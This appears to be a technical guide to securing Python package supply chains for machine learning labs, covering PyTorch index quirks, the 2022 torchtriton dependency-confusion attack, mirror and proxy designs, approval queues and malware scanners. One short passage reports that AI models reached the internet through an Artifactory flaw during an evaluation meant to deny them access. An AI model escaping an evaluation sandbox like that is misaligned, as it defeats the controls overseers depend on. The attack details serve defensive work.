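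The change may go unnoticed in projects with no locked dependencies. Mohanty reported in *CUDA 12.9* that a shared container image's configuration still listed PyTorch's deprecated CUDA 12.9 index as an extra index. pip searches extra indexes alongside PyPI, so when an extra index stops receiving releases, pip can install PyPI's default build, made for a different CUDA version, without reporting an error.

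### Automatic selection without a lockfile

uv can detect a machine's GPU and choose the matching PyTorch index. The researcher runs `uv pip install torch --torch-backend=auto`, and uv falls back to the CPU build if it finds no GPU. In mid-2026 this still worked only in uv's pip-style interface. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Install PyTorch with uv* spells out that the option has no effect on `uv lock`, `uv sync` or `uv run`, the commands that create and use `uv.lock`.

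The feature works poorly with lockfiles because its result depends on the machine running the command. A researcher who locks on a Mac would get the CPU build, but the cluster job needs a CUDA build. As a result, the easiest way to get a working GPU installation produces no lockfile.

uv does support lockfiles that cover several builds, but the user has to describe the choice in the project's configuration. One option is to choose the build by operating system, but that fails if some of the Linux machines have no GPU. The other is to define named alternatives, so that a laptop user runs `uv sync --extra cpu` and a job on the cluster runs `uv sync --extra cu130`. Both builds are then in one lockfile with their digests. It takes some care to set up, because the user must also tell uv that the two alternatives conflict.

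Locking PyTorch also used to be slow. According to matteius, the PyTorch index did not supply digests in 2023, so Pipenv had to download every wheel for a version and compute its digest. In one example, Pipenv downloaded eight wheels, about 12 GB, to write a single lockfile entry.

### Putting the PyTorch index behind a mirror

Nexus Repository, a widely used program for running internal mirrors, had trouble fetching PyTorch's builds because PyTorch's listings did not strictly follow PEP 503, the standard format for package indexes, although pip accepted them.

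Sonatype Nexus Community's *Sonatype PyTorch PyPI Improved Mirror* publishes corrected versions of PyTorch's package listings, with separate addresses for individual CUDA versions and for nightly builds. An administrator creates a proxy in Nexus using one of these addresses instead of PyTorch's, and researchers then install packages through Nexus with pip as usual.

Using the community project adds another group that the organisation has to trust. Sonatype, which makes Nexus, does not officially support the project and tells users not to file support tickets about it. Anyone who took over the project could direct Nexus to malicious files, and only lockfiles made before the takeover would catch the substitution.

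The adapted mirror doesn't solve the retention problem either. When PyTorch delists a nightly, the corrected listing will presumably lose it as well. Nexus can keep a copy only if someone requested that build through the proxy while it was still available.

### Keeping copies

The simplest fix is to copy a nightly into internal storage on the day someone locks it. The copy has to include every file in the lockfile, since PyTorch's nightlies can require an exact build of triton. Copying the files before locking also helps, because the lockfile then contains internal addresses and doesn't need editing later. The group downloads the files, compares their digests with PyTorch's listing, puts them on an internal index and generates the lockfile from that index. The storage should block overwrites, or the group will recreate the release-candidate problem on its own server.

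Suppose a group with V100 GPUs starts an experiment on 1 September 2026. It wants a compiler feature that is not in the 2.14 release, so it locks that day's nightly build, `2.15.0.dev20260901+cu126`, and all its dependencies. On 30 November, 90 days later, a reviewer asks for another run, and the group has to set up a fresh machine.

If the 60-day rule still applies, PyTorch removed the nightly from its listing around 31 October. A group that kept no copy will get an error if it used a pip requirements file, even though its version and digests are correct. If it used `uv.lock`, it has a fair chance of installing the nightly, because uv can try the recorded addresses. This will work if PyTorch still stores every file at the same address and nobody has made a change that requires a new resolution.

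If that fails, the group can't simply switch to a newer nightly, because PyTorch stopped building them for CUDA 12.6 on 7 September. Version 2.14 supports the V100 but lacks the feature. The group could compile PyTorch from the 1 September source code, if it knows the exact commit, but the resulting wheel would almost certainly have a different digest. Any difference in the results could then come from the new build.

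With an internal copy, the group installs the same files as in September and the digests match, even if PyTorch has since delisted, moved or deleted the nightly build.

Storage is cheap by comparison. Wheel sizes vary with the CUDA version and the range of GPUs a build supports, so a group has to add up its downloaded files to get the exact total for its own environment. A rough estimate is 6 GB per environment, based on matteius's 2023 figure of 1.5 GB for PyTorch and an allowance of 4.5 GB for triton, Nvidia's libraries and everything else. Fifty such environments in a year would occupy 300 GB if they shared no files. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost $7.50 a month.

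Most groups would do better to copy only the packages they lock than to copy every PyTorch nightly in case someone needs it. With three CUDA versions and five Python versions, at 1.5 GB per wheel, copying every nightly would add 22.5 GB a day. After a year the archive would hold about 8.2 TB and cost around $205 a month, not counting triton and the other dependencies. The exception is a group that often searches old nightlies for the change that broke its code, since it can't know in advance which days it will need.

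### Building in-house

An organisation can also compile PyTorch from source, which lets it choose the commit, the GPUs the build supports and how long to keep the result. PyTorch recommends this for V100 owners who want version 2.15 or later. Its instructions are to install the CUDA 12.6 toolkit, download the source, list the GPU generations to support and start the build.

Maintaining builds for other people takes more work. Red Hat's planning ticket *Build torch 2.9 for CUDA* lists a separate build of Triton, a new package collection for that PyTorch version, updates to PyTorch and its dependencies in the collection, and changes to the pipeline that uses them. Doing this every night would require automating nearly all of it.

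Compiled extensions, which contain their own GPU code and link directly to PyTorch's compiled libraries, add a further difficulty. Red Hat wanted to offer several PyTorch versions from one index, but its ticket *support multiple torch versions in the package index simultaneously* notes that a package built for one version might not work with another. The developers needed a way to stop users from installing incompatible combinations, and the ticket was unresolved.

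FlashAttention, a library that speeds up a central operation in language models, is a common example of such an extension. Its PyPI release is a source distribution that downloads a suitable wheel during the build, so a user who refuses source distributions can't install it from there. Astral's GPU indexes offer ready-made wheels of FlashAttention and other GPU packages for CUDA versions from 11.8 to 13.2, with 21 packages on the CUDA 12.8 index. The version label includes the required CUDA and PyTorch versions, so `2.8.3.post1+cu.12.6.torch.2.14` is a FlashAttention build for CUDA 12.6 and PyTorch 2.14. A researcher can lock that file and its digest, then install it without running any build code.

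These indexes help much less with nightlies. The labels on the CUDA 12.6 index cover PyTorch releases 2.6 to 2.14 but no nightlies. Someone who pairs FlashAttention with a PyTorch nightly may still have to compile FlashAttention and store the resulting wheel. Astral's suggested pip command adds its index alongside PyPI, so pip searches both, while its suggested uv command assigns the package to Astral's index.

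### Wheel variants

The wheel variants proposal would remove the need for a separate index for each GPU type. A project could publish all its builds under one version number on one index, and the installer would choose between them. *PEP 825* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2026) defines the file format, which adds a label to the end of the wheel's file name. In its example, PyTorch 2.13.0 has wheels labelled `cuda12.6`, `cuda13.0`, `cuda13.2` and `rocm7.2`, and a CPU wheel labelled `null`.

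When a user asks for PyTorch, the installer first selects the version and discards wheels for other operating systems and Python versions. It then downloads a small file listing what each wheel's label requires, such as a minimum CUDA version and certain GPU models. After checking the machine's driver and GPU, it discards the wheels that won't run and ranks the rest. CUDA 13 wheels come before CUDA 12 wheels, and the `null` wheel comes last because it works anywhere.

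The proposal would also allow a `pylock.toml` lockfile to list every variant, with a copy of the description the installer needs to choose between them. A researcher could then create the lockfile on a laptop and use it on the cluster, where the installer would pick a GPU wheel from the list. uv's automatic selection cannot do this at present. Two machines could still install different binaries from the same lockfile, so a group that wants to repeat an experiment exactly would also have to record which variant it used.

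By late 2026 the design was still incomplete. The forum thread *PEP 825* announced provisional acceptance of the file format, and that acceptance becomes final only when the whole series of proposals has been accepted. As of October, three more proposals were in preparation, covering hardware detection, building variants, and introducing and governing the system. The current version of the metadata format is a draft, and the specification forbids its use in production. PyTorch had already published experimental variants with versions 2.8 and 2.9, but told users to install them with a special version of uv.

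Hardware detection raises a security concern because some of the detection code may come as Python packages, which would run on the user's machine while the installer was still choosing what to install. The plan is to make these packages opt-in at first, and later to have the community maintain a trusted set that installers could enable by default. Organisations that don't want to run detection code could instead describe the target machine in a file, which would also suit container images built on a machine without a GPU.

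Variants would not stop the same package from differing between servers. Dekhtiar and colleagues warn that two sources may use the same label for different hardware requirements, and they leave users to ensure that the sources they combine are consistent. Variants also would not change how long PyTorch lists a nightly build, so a group that locks a nightly would still need its own copy.

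## Internal mirrors and caching proxies

A group that copies each locked nightly build into internal storage already runs a small package server. Many organisations go further and route all installations, including those from PyPI, through their own server. The protection this gives depends mostly on how the server handles requests for packages it does not hold.

### Three designs

Suppose a researcher asks for saucer, an imaginary package that nobody in the organisation has installed before.

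A full mirror holds a copy of everything on PyPI. Administrators build one with a program such as Bandersnatch, which copies new files on a schedule. The mirror serves those files without contacting PyPI, so it keeps working when PyPI or the internet connection is down. However, pip can't find a package released since the last scheduled run, and the mirror doesn't filter out malware.

When a researcher requests a package that a caching proxy does not have yet, such as saucer, the proxy downloads it from PyPI, as Alauda's *How to configure PyPI package management using Nexus Repository* describes. The researcher gets saucer within seconds, even if an attacker uploaded it five minutes ago. The proxy then serves the same file from its cache to the next person who requests it.

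The proxy's main security benefit is its log. *Why Priority Resolution can cause 404 in some cases* (Harel and Klein, 2025) shows log lines from Artifactory, a widely used commercial package server made by JFrog. The lines include the time, the package requested and the installer's version, and some include the user and the machine's address. After the LiteLLM attack, an organisation with such a log could search it for downloads of the two malicious versions. The search would miss machines that got the files another way, such as from a container image that a colleague had already built.

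A curated index holds only approved packages, so the request for saucer fails and the researcher has to ask for approval. Who decides, and how fast, depends on the approval queue. Mozilla.ai, which develops a competitor to LiteLLM, recommended this design for production systems after the attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* advises pulling packages through a private mirror that serves only vetted versions. Vetting each version matters because an index that admitted every version of LiteLLM would have served the malicious releases.

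The same product can usually run all three designs, so having an internal mirror is weak evidence of how well an organisation is protected. All three designs provide little protection if researchers' machines also look for packages elsewhere.

### How pip chooses between indexes

pip has two options for using an internal server, and they differ more than their names suggest. `--index-url` replaces PyPI with the server. `--extra-index-url` adds the server and keeps PyPI, which is convenient for a team that has a few private packages and wants everything else from the public index.

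*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) describes how pip pools files when several indexes are configured. pip lists every file under the requested name on any index. If the user has recorded hashes, it discards files that don't match one of them. It then discards files for the wrong platform or Python version, and the resolver picks the best of what remains, whichever index it came from. If two indexes hold unrelated packages that are both called tea, pip treats them as one package.

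An attacker needs only the name of a private package and a higher version number to carry out a dependency confusion attack. pip's documentation calls `--extra-index-url` unsafe for private packages for this reason. The developer Paul Brabban confirmed in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url* that the attack still works, and published harmless test packages so that others can check their own setup. The flaw has been listed in the public vulnerability catalogue since 2018, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, but pip's maintainers have declined to change the behaviour.

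Piwheels, an index of wheels for Raspberry Pi computers, deliberately offers extra files for projects on PyPI, and its users want pip to combine the two indexes. Stopping pip from ever merging indexes would break this arrangement, which is some reason to hesitate before making that change.

### The torchtriton attack

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's own package of the Triton compiler. PyTorch published it only on its nightly index, which it had designed for use together with PyPI. Nobody had registered the name torchtriton on PyPI. A command for installing a nightly under this arrangement had the following general form, with a placeholder for the server's address:

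```
pip install --pre torch --extra-index-url NIGHTLY_INDEX
```

The `--pre` option lets pip choose development versions. pip found the newest PyTorch build on the nightly index, then looked for its dependency torchtriton on both that index and PyPI. Between 25 and 30 December it found a package with that name on each, because an attacker had uploaded a malicious torchtriton to PyPI.

Sophos quotes the PyTorch team's explanation that the malicious copy was installed because "the PyPI index takes precedence". This is misleading because pip gives no index precedence and compares version numbers instead. The attacker could get the malicious copy installed by giving it a high enough version number. A team that believed the PyTorch team's explanation might try to fix the problem by reordering its indexes, which would not help.

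The malware collected usernames and environment variables, which often contain access keys. According to Bitdefender, it could also read the system's list of user accounts, the user's Git configuration, SSH keys and files in the home directory. It sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS turns domain names into network addresses, and a firewall that restricts web traffic may still let DNS queries through.

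According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, the malware ran only when some code imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. Neither installing the package nor running `import torch` would normally have triggered it. But another participant pointed out that PyTorch's new compiler was an important reason for trying the nightlies, and people who used the compiler presumably did import triton.

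The number of affected machines is unclear. Even an exact download count would not reveal it, because some people who downloaded torchtriton never imported it, and automated jobs may have downloaded it many times.

On their PyPI page, the uploader described the package as research into dependency confusion. The uploader later said they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). Someone replying in the forum thread advised against trusting the PyPI description. Anyone who had run the package still needed to replace their keys, because they had no way to confirm the deletion.

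PyTorch temporarily withdrew the nightlies that depended on torchtriton, took over the name on PyPI and removed the malicious version. It renamed its own package to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder under the new name on PyPI. The placeholder is probably the version 0.0.1 that pip found when a user tried and failed to install an old nightly in 2024.

Nvidia also uses placeholders for its CUDA packages. Placeholders take little effort to create, but someone has to register one for every new internal package, and each one publicly reveals that the name is in use. Stufft adds that a generic name may already be taken, and that some indexes forbid registering names defensively.

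### Priority rules in uv

uv did not exist in 2022, but its default behaviour would have prevented the attack. uv searches the indexes in the order the user lists them, with PyPI last, and stops at the first one that has the package. If the PyTorch index has torchtriton, uv ignores every version on PyPI, however high its number. Astral gives the torchtriton attack as an example of what the rule is for.

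The rule can cause problems in GPU work because PyTorch's index duplicates many packages from PyPI. If that index has only an old version of a library, uv won't use the newer one on PyPI, and the project may fail to resolve. Researchers can get past the error with the `unsafe-best-match` setting, but it pools versions from all indexes, much as pip does, which makes dependency confusion possible again.

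Marking the PyTorch index as `explicit`, as Astral recommends, avoids this problem, but uv then uses that index only for packages the user assigns to it. Astral's example assigns only torch. With that setting in December 2022, uv would have taken torchtriton, a transitive dependency most users had never heard of, from PyPI. The setting is safe only if the user assigns every package that exists solely on the PyTorch index, and checks again when PyTorch adds a dependency.

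Login errors can also make uv search the wrong index. By default, uv stops searching when an index returns a permission error, but tries the next index when it returns "not found". (uv keeps searching after a permission error from PyTorch's index, which returns one for missing packages.) If an internal server returns "not found" for private packages when a user isn't logged in, uv will therefore move on to PyPI. Some servers, including GitLab's, forward requests without a login to a public index. Since uv first tries without credentials, it may receive a public package from such a server and never log in. Setting `authenticate = "always"` for that index makes uv look for credentials first and report an error if it has none.

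### Combined repositories

An organisation can also combine the indexes on its own server. Artifactory calls the result a virtual repository, and Nexus calls it a group. Researchers configure one address with `--index-url`, so pip searches only that index. But when packages in different indexes share a name, the server selects which one to provide, and its defaults may be no safer than pip's.

JFrog's *Virtual Repositories* explains that Artifactory searches packages stored locally first, then its cached copies of remote packages, then the remote indexes. Unlike uv, however, Artifactory searches all of them when a client wants the latest version, even if it has already found a local copy. In JFrog's example, a company has version 0.0.1 of a private package called hello1234, and PyPI has version 0.0.2 of a package with the same name, so `pip install hello1234` fetches the version from PyPI.

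Administrators can fix this with an exclude pattern, which stops Artifactory from looking for certain names on a remote index. JFrog's *How to use Include/Exclude patterns?* recommends excluding all internal names. This also keeps the names out of requests to public servers, where an attacker might learn them. Patterns for virtual repositories do not apply to administrators, so an administrator who tests one from their own account may get a misleading result.

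Artifactory also has a setting called Priority Resolution. If an administrator turns it on for one repository, Artifactory takes a package's list of versions from repositories with the setting, and consults the others only if those don't have the package. Harel and Klein point out that installations can fail as a result, because pip picks a version from the list it receives, and the version it needs may be in a repository without the setting. They recommend using the same setting for all repositories that hold the same package. This is harmless in their example, which has two internal repositories. If one of the repositories is a proxy for PyPI, following the advice would restore the merging that the setting was meant to prevent.

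In Nexus, the order of repositories within a group can determine which one supplies a package. In the forum thread *Proxy repository taking precedence over Hosted when retrieving packages*, a user who did not know this had an order that caused packages to come from the proxy instead of the internal repository. For stronger protection, Sonatype's *Namespace Confusion* recommends routing rules, which block packages from a given repository if their path matches a pattern. npm lets a company reserve a prefix that covers all its packages, so one rule is enough. PyPI has no equivalent, so an organisation must either give its internal packages a common prefix or write a rule for each one.

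Google Cloud lets administrators assign a priority to each source in a combined repository. One reason it gives for using the feature is that pip has no search order.

The table applies these rules to the last week of December 2022, assuming that the malicious torchtriton had the higher version number.

| Configuration | Copy of torchtriton installed |
|---|---|
| pip with PyPI, and PyTorch's index as an extra | Malicious |
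| The same, with a caching proxy or full copy in place of PyPI | Malicious, once the mirror has fetched it |
| pip with PyTorch's index only | Genuine, but other dependencies may be missing |
| uv with PyTorch's index listed and default settings | Genuine |
| uv with PyTorch's index `explicit` and only torch assigned to it | Malicious |
| Artifactory combining both indexes, with no exclusions or priority | Malicious |
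| Artifactory with Priority Resolution for PyTorch's index only | Genuine |
| Artifactory or Nexus with a rule blocking torchtriton from PyPI | Genuine |
| Any installer with a complete set of digests from before 25 December | Genuine |

A blocking rule works only if somebody knows the package name in advance, and few laboratories would have thought to write one for torchtriton. Giving PyTorch's whole index priority over PyPI is more robust because it covers names nobody has considered. For private repositories, Stufft recommends copying the necessary public packages into the organisation's own index, preventing public and private packages from merging, and having everyone use `--index-url` with that index alone. A laboratory can include PyTorch's builds in that index. JFrog's *Configuring PyPI Remote Repositories in Artifactory with Registry Suffix* explains how to limit an Artifactory proxy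 to one part of PyTorch's index, such as the CPU builds.

### The rejection of PEP 708

All these remedies require configuration. Two months after the torchtriton attack, Stufft published a proposal that would have protected users by default. If pip found the same package name on several remote indexes, it would stop with an error unless the indexes supplied evidence that the packages were the same project.

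The proposal allowed two kinds of evidence. An index's operator could declare that a package "tracks" one on another index, which suits mirrors and Piwheels. Or a project's owner could list "alternate locations", which pip would accept only if every index where it found the package gave the same list. An attacker who registered torchtriton on PyPI could have listed PyTorch's index as an alternate location, but PyTorch's index would not have listed the attacker's package.

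The proposal was provisionally accepted in 2023, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implemented it. PyPI did so in 2024. By 2026, neither pip nor uv had implemented it, and no other index was known to have done so. A PyPI administrator checked how project owners had used the new field and found 880 entries, of which 813 linked to the project's source code and only 13 pointed to another index. Seven of those 13 belonged to one user, and most of the rest were broken links.

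Paul Moore, who had authority over the decision, rejected the proposal in April 2026. In *Proposal*, Moore (2026) argued that the proposal was holding up other work, because people could answer any new idea by asking why pip didn't just implement PEP 708. Another participant said nobody had acted first because PyTorch had little reason to publish the information until installers used it, and installers had little reason to add the feature until indexes like PyTorch's published the information.

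Moore expected index priority to replace it, since uv already had the feature and pip's developers planned to add it. PyPA's list of highlights for pip 26.2 does not include index priority. Stufft had already rejected an ordering rule, partly because the installer picks the wrong package without reporting an error if the order is wrong or a trusted index later adds an unrelated package with the same name. Ordinary pip users are still exposed to the weakness that allowed the torchtriton attack.

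### Malware that stays on mirrors

When PyPI removes a malicious package, it does not notify the mirrors that have copied it. *IntelliRadar* (2024), a study that collected reports of malicious packages from many sources, found more than 1,000 such packages still on public PyPI mirrors. The mirror at Tsinghua University had 781, Tencent's had 168, Douban's had 53, and two others had nine and one. The differences may partly reflect how much each mirror copies, but they also suggest that operators can avoid most of the problem by handling deletions carefully.

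Mirrors can keep malicious packages after PyPI removes them, and part of the cause is technical. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found malicious packages on mirrors in several countries, and notes that some mirroring methods, including Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 12 PyPI mirrors for samples of malware that PyPI had already removed.

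These studies looked at public mirrors. A private caching proxy holds far fewer packages, but somebody in the organisation requested each one, so a malicious file in its cache has probably reached at least one machine. After PyPI removes a release, the proxy may drop it from its listing at the next refresh but still serve the file to anyone whose lockfile contains the file's address. Nexus also applies blocking rules to cached files, so an administrator can stop the proxy from serving a malicious file without first finding and deleting every copy.

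A mirror's update delay does not reduce the average exposure to malware, even though PyPI may remove the malware before the mirror copies it. The malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for 2 hours and 32 minutes. A full mirror that updates once a day would have had about an 11% chance of copying them, and would then have served them for 24 hours if the next update deleted them. The average exposure is therefore 2 hours and 32 minutes, the same as using PyPI directly, and it is much longer if the mirror does not copy deletions. A deliberate waiting period avoids this problem because it holds back each release for a fixed time, but it requires the mirror to pass on PyPI's upload times.

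The delay also holds back fixes. If a mirror updates daily, researchers wait an average of 12 hours for a new release. A caching proxy has a shorter delay, which depends on how long it keeps each package's list of versions. Artifactory's default is two hours for several package formats, including npm's. Installers may add up to ten minutes, because PyPI allows clients to reuse a listing for that long. pip began doing this in version 26.2, so a researcher who needs a release from the last few minutes now has to use `--refresh-package`.

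### The consumption framework

Official guidance has often recommended mirrors to keep packages available. The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F), first developed at Microsoft, is a set of requirements for organisations that use open-source code. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adopted it in November 2022. *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F* (White and Wheeler, 2022) presents it as the counterpart to SLSA, a framework for software producers.

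S2C2F has four levels, and its requirements for bringing in outside code begin at Level 1. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* lists two of these requirements, using a package manager (ING-1) and keeping a local copy of each package (ING-2). Both also apply at higher levels. Microsoft advises organisations to aim for Level 3 and describes Level 4 as an aspiration. Cloudsmith, which sells package hosting, says the levels progress from basic control over incoming code to "hermetic" infrastructure, in which a build can use only declared inputs.

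Microsoft justifies keeping a local copy mainly by the risk that a public index goes down or a package disappears. It cites the left-pad incident of 2016, when a developer withdrew a tiny npm package and broke the builds of many projects that depended on it. A plain caching proxy in front of PyPI would satisfy ING-1 and ING-2, but it would also have fetched and kept the malicious torchtriton. A laboratory that reports Level 1 compliance has shown it can keep working during a PyPI outage, but it may have no control over which packages its researchers install.

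A mirror makes an organisation less vulnerable to PyPI outages, but if the mirror itself goes down, every new installation fails, including those on newly rented GPU machines. uv normally stops with an error if an index fails while it is fetching a package. This is safer than falling back to PyPI, which would bypass the mirror's rules, but it leaves researchers waiting for an administrator. A second copy of the mirror reduces the risk of an outage, provided both servers have the same exclusions and priorities.

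### Securing the mirror itself

An attacker who controls a mirror can send malicious files to every machine that installs from it. Installers can detect the substitution only by checking the files against digests recorded earlier. Many mirrors also hold passwords for private indexes. A caching proxy is often one of the few systems that can communicate with both restricted research machines and the internet, so an attacker could use it to send data out as well as to get in.

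Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models reached the internet during an evaluation in which they were supposed to have no internet access. They did so through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which JFrog has since fixed.

Administrators should install security updates for the mirror as promptly as for any server exposed to the internet. A firewall can restrict the mirror's outgoing connections to the indexes it copies, and researchers' accounts should not have permission to overwrite its files. These two restrictions limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, which updates cannot fix.

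The design also affects how far an organisation can isolate the mirror. A caching proxy needs an outside connection whenever someone requests a new package. A full copy or a curated index can work without one if administrators download the files on a separate machine and transfer them in batches. For an evaluation that must have no route to the internet, a small index filled beforehand is safer than a proxy, though researchers then have to know which packages they will need.

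## Allowlists and approval queues

With a curated index, every package new to the organisation must go through an approval queue, which takes up reviewers' time for as long as the index exists. A laboratory can sustain the queue only if researchers request few packages, or if a person has to examine only a small share of them.

### One request

Suppose a little-known library called saucer was released with a paper. A researcher can't install it from the curated index, so they fill in a request.

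The Alan Turing Institute in London publishes the questions it asks at this stage. Its Data Safe Haven software sets up trusted research environments, which are closed computer systems for work on sensitive data such as health records. Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy* requires the researcher to say whether the package is the most widely supported one for its purpose, what it would let them do that they can't do now, and what risks it or its dependencies might bring. A machine learning laboratory should also ask where the researcher found the package's name, because a link in the paper is much better evidence than a chatbot's suggestion.

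A reviewer then works out what else saucer would install. They resolve its dependencies on an isolated machine without credentials and refuse source distributions, because their build code can run during resolution. If saucer needs eight packages that the index also lacks, the reviewer has nine packages to check, and the researcher has probably heard of only one of them. Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists* gives an R example in which three packages and their dependencies take up eight lines of the list.

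The reviewer compares each item's name with those of popular packages, looks up known vulnerabilities, and checks who published it and how long it has existed. A scanner searches the files for suspicious code. Both should examine the files from PyPI rather than the project's GitHub repository, because an attacker with a stolen publishing token can upload code that never appeared on GitHub. Both should also check the whole package. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) analysed 92 malicious packages that its scanner caught on PyPI in spring 2025. The malicious code was in `setup.py` in 35, in the initialiser that runs on import in 19, and in other source files in 38.

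At the Turing Institute, a member of the project team accepts or rejects each package request, and must explain any rejection so that a later request can address the objection. The policy is to accept requests unless security concerns outweigh them. The administrators of each running environment then decide whether to adopt the updated list, so a researcher may be unable to install a package even after it is approved.

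The last step is to copy the approved files into the curated index and record their digests, who approved them and when. The researcher then repeats the original pip command and gets saucer.

This process protects honest researchers from code they know little about, but it does much less against a researcher who intends harm. When operators of trusted research environments discussed this, one point in their notes was that such a person could write the malicious code inside the environment (RSE TRE Community, *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs*, 2023).

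### What an approval covers

An approval can apply to a package name, one version, or files with particular digests. The table shows what happens if an attacker later takes over an approved package or controls another index that the mirror fetches files from.

| Approval by | New malicious release | Malicious wheel added to an approved release | Substituted file with the same name and version | Work after an update |
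|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | None |
| Version | Refused | Admitted | Admitted | One approval per release |
| Digest | Refused | Refused | Refused | One approval per release, plus any files added later |

The Data Safe Haven approves packages by name, listed one per line in a plain text file. Listing LiteLLM by name would not have stopped its malicious releases, but approving specific versions would have. Version approval still leaves a smaller gap, because an attacker who controls a project can add a wheel to a recent release.

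Approval by digest closes that gap but can be inconvenient. A compiled package with wheels for three operating systems and four Python versions has twelve files, and a researcher with an unusual machine may find that nobody recorded the digest of the file they need. A sensible compromise is to have people approve versions and have the index record the digests of all the files available at the time of approval.

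Later versions of approved packages need their own rule because there are so many. Montaruli and colleagues followed 584 Python dependencies of a large software company for 37 days, and the maintainers published 1,596 releases in that time, or about 300 a week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 75 hours a week, not counting requests for new packages. The company wouldn't need every release, so a reviewer could wait until someone requests one and then read only the changes since the last approved version.

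A laboratory can also admit some updates without human review. For example, it could accept a new release of an approved package if the release has passed the waiting period, adds no unfamiliar dependency, and the scanner finds no problems. Anything else would go to a reviewer, with urgent security fixes at the front of the queue. This rule is weaker than a review, but reviewers who face 300 releases a week are unlikely to read them carefully.

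### How long researchers wait

There are no published figures on how many new packages a machine learning laboratory requests, so these numbers are assumptions. If researchers make 60 requests a week and each package brings eight dependencies that the index doesn't have, reviewers must check 60 × 9 = 540 items a week. At 15 minutes each, that takes 135 hours, or 3.4 full-time reviewers on a 40-hour week. Fifteen minutes is enough for the basic checks, but not for reading a large library.

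The waiting time depends on how much spare capacity the reviewers have. If items arrive at random, review times vary randomly and the reviewers work through a single queue as one team, the mean time from an item's arrival to its decision is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates in items per week. The table applies this to 540 arrivals a week.

| Capacity per week | Full-time reviewers | Mean time per item |
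|---|---|---|
| 560 | 3.50 | 2 working hours |
| 550 | 3.44 | 4 working hours |
| 545 | 3.41 | 1 working day |
| 541 | 3.38 | 1 week |

From the top row to the bottom row, the team's capacity falls by 19 items, which is less than five hours of one person's time. A manager who staffs the queue to match its average load will therefore get very long waits, and one day of sick leave is enough to cause them. With only three reviewers, capacity falls to 480 and the backlog grows by 60 items every week.

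The formula also underestimates the mean time per item, because it treats the items as arriving separately. If the nine items of each request arrive together, the mean is five times as long, or ten working hours at a capacity of 560 and five weeks at 541. The researcher can't install saucer until the reviewers have approved all nine.

The load should fall as the index fills, because new requests will increasingly depend on packages it already holds. With four unseen dependencies per request instead of eight, the same 60 requests would take 75 hours a week. Researchers form their opinion of the system in the first few months, which are also the hardest.

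### What scanners can take over

A scanner could check every item so that people review only the ones it flags. Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is malicious, and the scanner flags 95% of malicious items and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 items, it will flag on average 0.95 malicious ones and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged items will be malicious.

A laboratory could probably tolerate this. Its 540 items a week would produce five or six alarms, which at an hour each would take less than a day's work instead of 135 hours. Keeping the reviewer attentive would be harder, because a malicious item would arrive only about once in 18 weeks, after the reviewer had dismissed around a hundred alarms in a row.

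PyPI's position is different because its administrators see every upload. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, found false alarm rates of 15% to 97% in the scanners they tested. PyPI's maintainers told them that even 0.01% would be too high, because PyPI gets about 20,000 releases a week and the maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to deal with malware reports. PyPI introduced its own automated checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later.

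Newer scanners do far better. Montaruli and colleagues ran theirs on 91,949 releases from PyPI's live feed. It caught 83% of the malware when they allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless releases, and 43% when they allowed them on 0.1%. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over five weeks. The scan raised 31 false alarms, 25 of them on test or demonstration packages. The detector in *PyFEX* (2026) follows the paths a program could take and uses a language model to judge the resulting record. It flagged 222 packages, and the ten mistakes came mainly from the language model.

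| Scanner | Malicious packages flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, 1% setting | 180 | 781 | 19% | 36 |
| Montaruli and colleagues, 0.1% setting | 92 | 81 | 53% | 124 |
| *MalGuard* | 113 | 31 | 78% | Not measured |
| *PyFEX* | 212 | 10 | 95% | Not measured |

The share of real alarms is much higher than in the calculation, partly because malware was more common in the feed that Montaruli and colleagues used, where about 1 release in 425 was malicious. A laboratory's requests probably contain less malware, so more of its alarms would be false. The last column matters more for an approval queue, since an item that raises no alarm may go straight into the index. At the 1% setting, one malicious release in six would have gone straight in.

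Results on prepared test sets are less reliable. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports only 2 false alarms from its detector, compared with 1,927 to 2,117 from existing tools on the same packages. Montaruli and colleagues built a model that caught 95% of the malware in a standard test set, but only about 69% on PyPI's live feed with the same allowance for false alarms. When they disguised the malicious code in the test set, detection fell to 24%. Training on disguised examples raised it to 87%. GuardDog, a free rule-based scanner, found under 7% of the malware in the undisguised set with a 1% allowance for false alarms.

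Montaruli and colleagues also applied their scanner, on a very sensitive setting, to the 1,596 releases used by the software company. On the general feed, this setting wrongly flagged 10% of harmless releases and caught 91% of the malware. At the company, it raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 2.9% of releases. None of the company's packages came under attack in that period, so the trial could not measure detection there, but it suggests that scanning updates to established packages creates little work.

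### Review by language models

A language model can help the reviewer by reading a package's code and giving reasons for its verdict. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on files from 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, using five styles of prompt and several randomness settings. The models rarely missed malware but often flagged harmless packages as malicious. In 51% of the configurations, fewer than half of the packages the model flagged were malicious.

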